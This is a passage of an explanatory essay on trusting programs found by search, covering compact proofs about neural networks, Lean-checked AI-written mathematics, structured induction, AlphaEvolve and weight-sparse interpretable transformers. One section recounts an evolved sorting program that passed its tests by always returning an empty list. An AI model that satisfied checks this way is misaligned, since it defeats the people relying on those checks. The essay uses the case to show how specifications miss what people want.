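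Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the network but gave weaker guarantees. They also found that, for proofs of the same length, the guarantees were stronger when the network matched the explanation more closely.

Testing these networks on every list gave the best guarantee that they were correct, and it didn't require an explanation of how they work. But there would be 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible lists of ten numbers. When there are too many inputs to test them all, an explanation can make verification feasible.

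The main obstacle was small, irregular errors. When the researchers replaced each of several tables in the network with a simple approximation, the combined error was small. But to bound that error without multiplying the tables out, they had to assume that all the errors reinforced each other, which made the bound orders of magnitude too large. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

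### A failed proof as a test of understanding

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used such proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks learned to combine two shuffles of five cards into the single shuffle that has the same effect. There are 120 shuffles of five cards, so there are 14,400 pairs.

One earlier explanation was that the networks sort shuffles into families, called cosets, and respond the same way to every member of a family. Wu and colleagues found more structure, in which each group of neurons works with a small set of points in space and applying a shuffle only makes those points trade places.

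To turn this explanation into a proof, they built an ideal network that follows it exactly. The ideal network is so symmetrical that its lead, the gap between its scores for the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, is the same for all 14,400 pairs. They therefore had to run it only once to find the lead. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If even the largest possible difference could not erase the lead, the real network must also be right.

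They trained 100 networks. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to run a network on every pair. For 45 of the networks, the proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. Proofs based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

For roughly half the networks, the new proofs guaranteed nothing either. The researchers inspected these networks and found that many didn't fit their explanation. In some, for example, certain pairs of points had no neurons. Without the failed proofs, the researchers might have believed they understood all 100 networks.

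A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a proof can be too pessimistic and fail even when the explanation is right. The usual test, in which researchers alter part of a network and watch what happens, can also mislead. Wu and colleagues ran such tests on a network that they knew didn't fit the coset explanation, and still got the kind of results that others had taken as evidence for it.

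*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines a similar gap in the account of the network that adds on a circle. Earlier work described the formula but not how the neurons compute it. Listing the neurons' output for every input would fill the gap, but it would explain little because it shortens nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

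### Larger networks

People wrote all these proofs by hand for particular networks and tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate writing them with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of a few features. In principle, a standard procedure can turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes.

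So far, the procedure gives no useful guarantee for a whole language model, even a small one with 33 million parameters. The proof has to carry the error from each layer into the next. If every layer could double the existing error and add 0.01 of its own, the bound after ten layers would be

0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10.23,

however small the actual error was. The procedure does give meaningful bounds for some single layers. The researchers also trained crosscoders in which one feature dominates each neuron's input, which reduces one source of error.

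Other researchers use automatic verifiers to check explanations. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a small part of a network that does the same job as the whole. They join the part and the whole into one network and use a verifier to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a continuous region, as in equivalence checking. On networks that classify images, they found that parts identified from samples alone could stop matching the whole after tiny changes to the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly tries to prove that a mechanism seen on one input also operates on nearby inputs.

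In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved limits on how far a layer of a language model can differ from the more readable network that researchers study in its place. Their verifiers can't yet handle a full model.

Automatic proofs about networks can be as opaque as the networks themselves. Verifiers may contain bugs, so some produce a proof that a simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes these proofs as extremely large and reports cutting them by 37% to 82% by removing unnecessary facts. The smaller proofs are quicker to check but not necessarily easier to understand.

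### What the specification leaves out

A specification may omit something people wanted, and verification won't reveal the omission. Search makes such omissions more dangerous because it may return programs that no sensible author would write.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a search meant to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. The search returned a program that always produced an empty list, which counts as sorted.

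A proof wouldn't have helped, because the program met the specification. The solution is to also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Anyone who read the program would have noticed the problem at once, but if it had been opaque, people would have had to think of the missing requirement themselves.

Even a complete specification of a program's output can leave out properties that matter, such as running time. Two cryptographic programs may always give the same answers, but if one takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, an attacker who times it may be able to work out the key. Checking that the programs' outputs match wouldn't reveal this. Fiat Cryptography's code has no jumps, which removes one common cause of such timing differences.

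For many tasks that people give to neural networks, nobody can write an exact specification. Hutter concedes that his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. Gross and colleagues' guarantees are for an exact task and assume that every list is equally likely, so a network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95% might make all its mistakes on the lists that matter most to its users.

### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

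On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

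If Lean accepts a proof, people can be confident that the formal statement is true without reading the proof. They still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula can mean something different in Lean than in an ordinary paper. The formal statement is a specification, and like any specification, it can have gaps.

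A Lean proof may not help readers understand why the theorem is true, and a manuscript without one may contain an illuminating argument that turns out to be wrong. Mathematicians had hardly begun to read the manuscripts in the days after their release, so nobody knew how many would remain hard to understand.

Williamson traces this separation of proof from understanding back about fifty years, to the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians reduced the problem to thousands of cases and used a computer to check them. A later computer proof, 200 terabytes long, shows that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives the same colour to some three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², although this can be avoided up to 7,824. The proof leaves no real doubt about the result, but it gives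 no memorable reason why the limit is 7,824.

Williamson argues that mathematicians have for centuries used proof as a stand-in for understanding, which is harder to measure. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people target it. If people reward systems for proofs, he expects more proofs without understanding.

### Trust without transparency

Most programs have neither a formal proof nor a full explanation, yet people rely on them. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend this reliance for computer simulations. They argue that someone can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can follow or explain the steps in between. By reliable they mean that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism.

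Durán and Formanek accept the opacity that Humphreys described, but argue that people can still be justified in trusting an opaque program. They list four sources of evidence for its reliability: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

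Their argument applies naturally to programs found by search, but such a program often has no track record. One could use the search method's record instead, but the resulting estimate depends on which programs are counted. Suppose 990 of the last 1,000 programs from a search were correct, but only half of those as long as the new one were. The new program's chance of being correct could then be put at 99% or 50%. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which record to use the generality problem, and it affects every theory that bases justification on reliability. Knowing how a program works would help with the choice, because it would show which earlier programs are similar in the ways that matter.

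A good record also covers only the conditions in which people collected it. For example, nobody could have predicted from the record of Thompson's evolved circuit that it would become unsteady when he heated or cooled it. Durán and Formanek include tests under changed conditions among their sources of evidence, but somebody has to think of changing the temperature, and an explanation of the circuit would have suggested it.

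Reliability is also an average over inputs, so it offers little assurance when an attacker can choose the input. The faulty sign program is right on more than 99.9999999% of inputs, which is enough if the inputs are random, but an attacker who knows that it fails on the most negative integer can make it fail every time. For cryptographic code, a formal proof is therefore much better evidence than a long record of success. For a weather simulation, which nobody could prove correct anyway, a good record may be the best evidence available.

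## Searching for programs that people can read

Wolfram argues that a system can't be predictable and also use the full power of computation. If he is right, a search that accepts only readable programs should find worse programs, or none at all.

On some tasks the loss might be total. Wolfram evolved rules for a three-colour cellular automaton to produce a pattern that starts from a single cell and lasts exactly 40 steps. Different runs found rules that did this in different ways, and none seemed to follow a clear "mechanical procedure". In the rule array, a person can solve a similar task by putting one special rule in the right row. But the automaton applies the same 27-entry rule everywhere, which leaves no obvious place for a counter, so a search for readable rules might find nothing.

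Most programs are larger than 27 entries. Researchers have steered larger searches towards readable programs in several ways, and some have measured the trade-offs.

### Dividing the problem first

*The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) describes structured induction, a method that Shapiro and Tim Niblett developed after chess experts found ID3's decision trees unreadable. An expert breaks the problem into smaller named questions and keeps dividing them until a programmer can code each remaining question directly. ID3 then learns a small tree for each named question, starting at the bottom. Once the expert approves a tree, it becomes a single question in the tree above.

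The first test was the endgame of king and pawn against king, with the lone king to move. The program had to decide whether each of 83,622 positions was won or drawn. The finished top-level tree has six yes-or-no questions, and a "yes" to any of them means the side with the pawn wins. One question is whether the pawn can simply advance to the far end of the board. Another covers positions where the lone king can stop either of two threats but not both.

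For comparison, Shapiro had ID3 build 128 trees from the same low-level questions without the expert's division. All of them, and the structured version, were right on every position. He measured running cost as memory multiplied by time:

| Tree | Cost of classifying every position (kilobyte-seconds) |
|---|---|
| Structured | 10,832 |
| Unstructured, cheapest | 8,025 |
| Unstructured, average | 13,979 |
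| Unstructured, most expensive | 19,264 |

The structured tree used about 23% fewer resources than the average unstructured tree and 35% more than the most efficient one. Only 36 of the 128 unstructured trees used fewer.

The second test was harder. White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and there are 209,718 positions with White to move. The structured program had nine trees on four levels. This time it took about 18% more computation to run than the unstructured trees did on average.

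The bigger drawback was the human labour required. After four weeks of work, the second program was wrong on 1,918 positions, or just under 1%. After another six weeks, with help from the chess master Danny Kopec, it was wrong on 15. Shapiro then obtained a complete table of answers to check the program against. Because the program could print its reasons for each answer, he found and fixed the last 15 errors in under two hours. The comparison also exposed a mistake in the table, which listed a position as a win although the supposed winning move led to stalemate.

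Most of what the program knew came from the people who divided the problem. White wins 61.9% of the positions, so a correct verdict supplies on average

−0.619 log₂ 0.619 − 0.381 log₂ 0.381 = 0.959 bits.

With the division, ID3 needed only 61 examples to learn a program that supplied all 0.959 bits. When Shapiro gave it the same examples without the division, its trees supplied an average of 0.151 bits. He credits the division with the other 0.808 bits, or 84% of the total, though he adds that ID3 may just work badly with many questions at once.

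The comparison doesn't measure what a search could gain by using questions that no person would think of. The unstructured trees used questions that the structured work had produced, and Shapiro says he doesn't know how he would have built the trees otherwise. The figures therefore measure only what is lost by arranging human questions in a readable way.

The evidence of readability is also weak, because Shapiro relied on his own judgement and didn't check it with other readers. He admits that some questions in the first program became "cumbersome and internally opaque" as he patched them to remove single errors, so a tree with a clear structure can still contain questions that are hard to read. In the second program, he allowed at most seven questions per tree and tried to keep the code for each question to one screen. When the code for one question grew to 55 lines, he split the question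 into five.

Gaines is more pessimistic about the format itself, arguing in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* that decision trees and if-then rules are both generally hard to understand on substantial problems. He rebuilds the solution to the second endgame in a notation that can be more compact.

### Letting a language model write the candidates

Structured induction needs an expert who can divide up the problem. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve bring in human knowledge through a language model trained on a great deal of human-written code.

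Both systems can search for a program that constructs an object instead of for the object itself. A list of 500 points in eight dimensions contains 4,000 coordinates, while a program that generates the points might fit on a page. A program that short must exploit some regularity in the points, which a reader has a chance of spotting. FunSearch found its cap set this way. It also found better methods for packing items into bins, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026).

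Starting from human code changes which programs a search is likely to find. Suppose a useful idea takes ten symbols of code, each with 50 possible values. Random typing produces those ten symbols about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. A language model that gives each correct symbol a probability of one half, once the earlier ones are in place, produces them about once in 1,024 attempts, which makes the idea about 10¹⁴ times as likely.

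So a language model could easily supply the factor of about a million that the counting argument's example required. But it favours familiar code, and plenty of familiar code is hard to follow. AlphaEvolve's hypercube program contained a common programming idiom, reversing binary digits, but also a lot of code that did nothing useful.

The same preference could make some good programs harder to find. Massalin's sign function uses the carry flag in an unusual way, and a model trained only on ordinary code would probably rarely propose anything like it.

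Readable code may also not answer the important question. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, describes AlphaEvolve's work on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. It often produced programs that were themselves search methods, specialised for different phases of the work.

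A program of that kind might make random changes to a set of points, keep any change that helps, and stop after an hour. Those instructions are easy to understand, but they don't explain why the resulting set is so large. A direct construction is more useful to a reader, because the rule that places each point can be the start of a proof.

Some results from 2026 do have that form. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* reports that the computer scientist Donald Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a longstanding problem about splitting a network into cycles that each visit every point. The solution was a closed formula, which a person can study and try to prove correct. Another system, DeepMind's Aletheia, has produced several papers with minimal human intervention.

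Nobody appears to have measured how much lower programs score when this kind of search favors readable ones. One way to measure this would be to run AlphaEvolve twice on the same problems with the same budget, once as usual and once with a penalty for long or tangled code. The difference between the best scores would show the loss from that particular penalty.

### Removing most of a network's connections

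Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much efficiency neural networks lose when they are made easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The idea is that a neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over many other neurons.

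To measure readability, they chose 20 simple tasks in which the model has to pick between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They called what remained the task's circuit and counted its connections. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted Python code equally well.

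One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to quotation marks of either kind. A second neuron's value is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the place where the text ends. The sign of that value sets the closing mark.

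A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It takes a signal that marks every opening bracket, averages it over the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list.

This explanation predicts that the network will mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten symbols but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues tested long lists, and the complete network made this mistake, as did dense networks of similar ability. Adding a comment with unmatched opening brackets could also cause the opposite mistake in the sparse network.

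Predicting a failure on new inputs is much better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Even the bracket explanation leaves out 59 components, which have 1,217 connections between them.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as a dense model of comparable ability. This is partly because the methods are immature. Training leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and the software doesn't take full advantage of the zeros. Gao and colleagues expect improvements, but think sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

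At a fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller and the model worse at predicting code. But within the range the researchers tested, widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits easier to read and the predictions better. A wider network has more possible places for each connection.

They haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is close to what Wolfram expects.

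*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This strengthens the case for sparse training in small models. The dense comparison models include one with 70 million parameters, so the result doesn't settle whether the method would work on a large language model.

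A network can be hard to understand even when each neuron has few connections. Wolfram trained a "mesh" network in which each neuron receives input from at most two others. It learned the same function as an ordinary network with about the same total number of connections, but he still found it hard to understand how it worked. He had fixed the wiring in advance, so all information had to pass from neighbour to neighbour. Gao and colleagues instead let training choose which connections to keep. That may be why their neurons correspond to recognisable concepts, although nobody has compared the two designs directly.

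A sparse network might also help people understand a dense one that already exists. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with extra layers that translate between the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. If this approach can be extended, people could use the sparse model when they want to study something and otherwise keep using the dense one, which takes less compute.

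### Do people do better after seeing the program?

Counting connections doesn't show whether a person has understood anything. Michie proposed a stricter test, ultra-strong machine learning, which a system passes if people who see the program it has learned become measurably better at the task. In 2018 Stephen Muggleton and colleagues reported the first demonstration, in which people who saw rules a computer had learned became better at classifying new examples.

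Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether a learned program could also make people worse. Their system, MIPlain, learned to win at noughts and crosses. The researchers had supplied it with the concept of a *pair*, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. It learned these rules for the first player:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
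- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent's reply you have no pairs but can win in two.

The second rule works because an opponent with no pair can't win immediately and can block only one of your two pairs. Without the concept of a pair, a player would have to consider every reply and look for a winning answer to each.

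The first three trials used ordinary noughts and crosses. The participants were undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The explanations had no consistent effect. The researchers suspected that the adults already knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

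Ninety people from Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in the main trial. Everyone answered 15 questions, practised on nine positions, and then answered 15 more questions, which were rotated and flipped versions of the first set. Everyone found out which practice moves were right, and one of the two groups also received explanations in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules. The researchers analysed 58 people, 29 from each group, whose scores before training were neither very high nor very low.

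| Positions that the player could win in | Result for the group with explanations |
|---|---|
| One move | no better than the other group |
| Two moves | better than the other group (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | worse after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Testing three kinds of position gives three chances of a fluke, so a simple correction multiplies each p-value by three, giving 0.084 for the benefit and 0.015 for the harm. Only the harm would then meet the usual 5% threshold.

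Ai and colleagues also ran the trial on 13 people from a course at the University of Bamberg. After they excluded the highest and lowest scorers, one group had seven members and the other had two, which is too few to show much.

Participants who chose better moves couldn't always explain them. The researchers asked 30 of the online participants to describe their strategies. For positions winnable in two moves, only 2 of the 37 answers from people who had seen the explanations were high-quality, compared with 1 of 33 from the others. Nobody gave a high-quality answer for positions winnable in three.

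Ai and colleagues interpret the results using what they call a *cognitive window*. They conjecture that a learned program harms people if learning it requires searching through too many possible rules, and that it helps only if applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move fails the second condition because it only tells players to do what they would do anyway.

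For the first condition, they estimate the number of possible rules from the number of clauses, the separate statements that make up a rule. With the building blocks in this game, a rule of *n* clauses is one of about 32^*n* possibilities. The written answers suggested that the online participants could handle two clauses and the students four:

- two clauses: 32² = 1,024 possible rules
- four clauses: 32⁴ = 1,048,576
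- seven clauses, as in the rule for winning in three: 32⁷, or about 34 billion.

The estimate fits the results, but it comes from the same experiment, so it still needs testing on new people and new tasks. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) also uses the idea of a cognitive window and examines whether the order in which people learn concepts matters. It attributes the advantage of a good order to learners needing fewer examples.

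These limits are much tighter than the seven questions that Shapiro allowed in each chess tree. A rule that an expert can read can still be harmful to a beginner. Shapiro's experts had helped to build the trees over several weeks, while the people playing the Island Game had a single session of at most about an hour.

### What readability has cost so far

| Restriction | Evidence of readability | Measured cost |
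|---|---|---|
| Experts divide the chess problem (Shapiro) | the author's judgement | from 23% less to 18% more running cost than the average unstructured tree, plus weeks of expert work |
| A language model writes source code (AlphaEvolve) | researchers' attempts to explain individual programs | none published, as far as is known |
| Most weights are zero (Gao and colleagues) | circuits 16 times smaller; three explained by hand | 100 to 1,000 times as much computing |
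| Game rules use the concept of a pair (Ai and colleagues) | players' scores before and after | no loss for a two-move win, where the rule takes less mental effort than a search |

Readability added little overhead in chess endgames and a children's game, where people already had useful concepts to give the search. The sparse networks had to learn their concepts during training, and the overhead was hundreds of times higher. That difference may have more to do with how much people knew beforehand than with readability itself. The tasks also differ so much in size that we can't tell from these figures how the overhead grows with difficulty.

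In the chess endgames, the readable programs were right on every position, so requiring readability didn't reduce accuracy there. But both endgames clearly had a solution in terms people could recognise. A harder test of Wolfram's claim would use a task where no known readable program does as well as the best opaque one.

Researchers also seem not to have measured efficiency and human understanding on the same programs. Nobody has reported showing one group of people a sparse network's circuits and another group a dense network's, then asking both groups to predict the networks' mistakes. Such a trial could show whether a circuit 16 times smaller is small enough to help people or, like the seven-clause rule, leaves them worse off than no explanation would.
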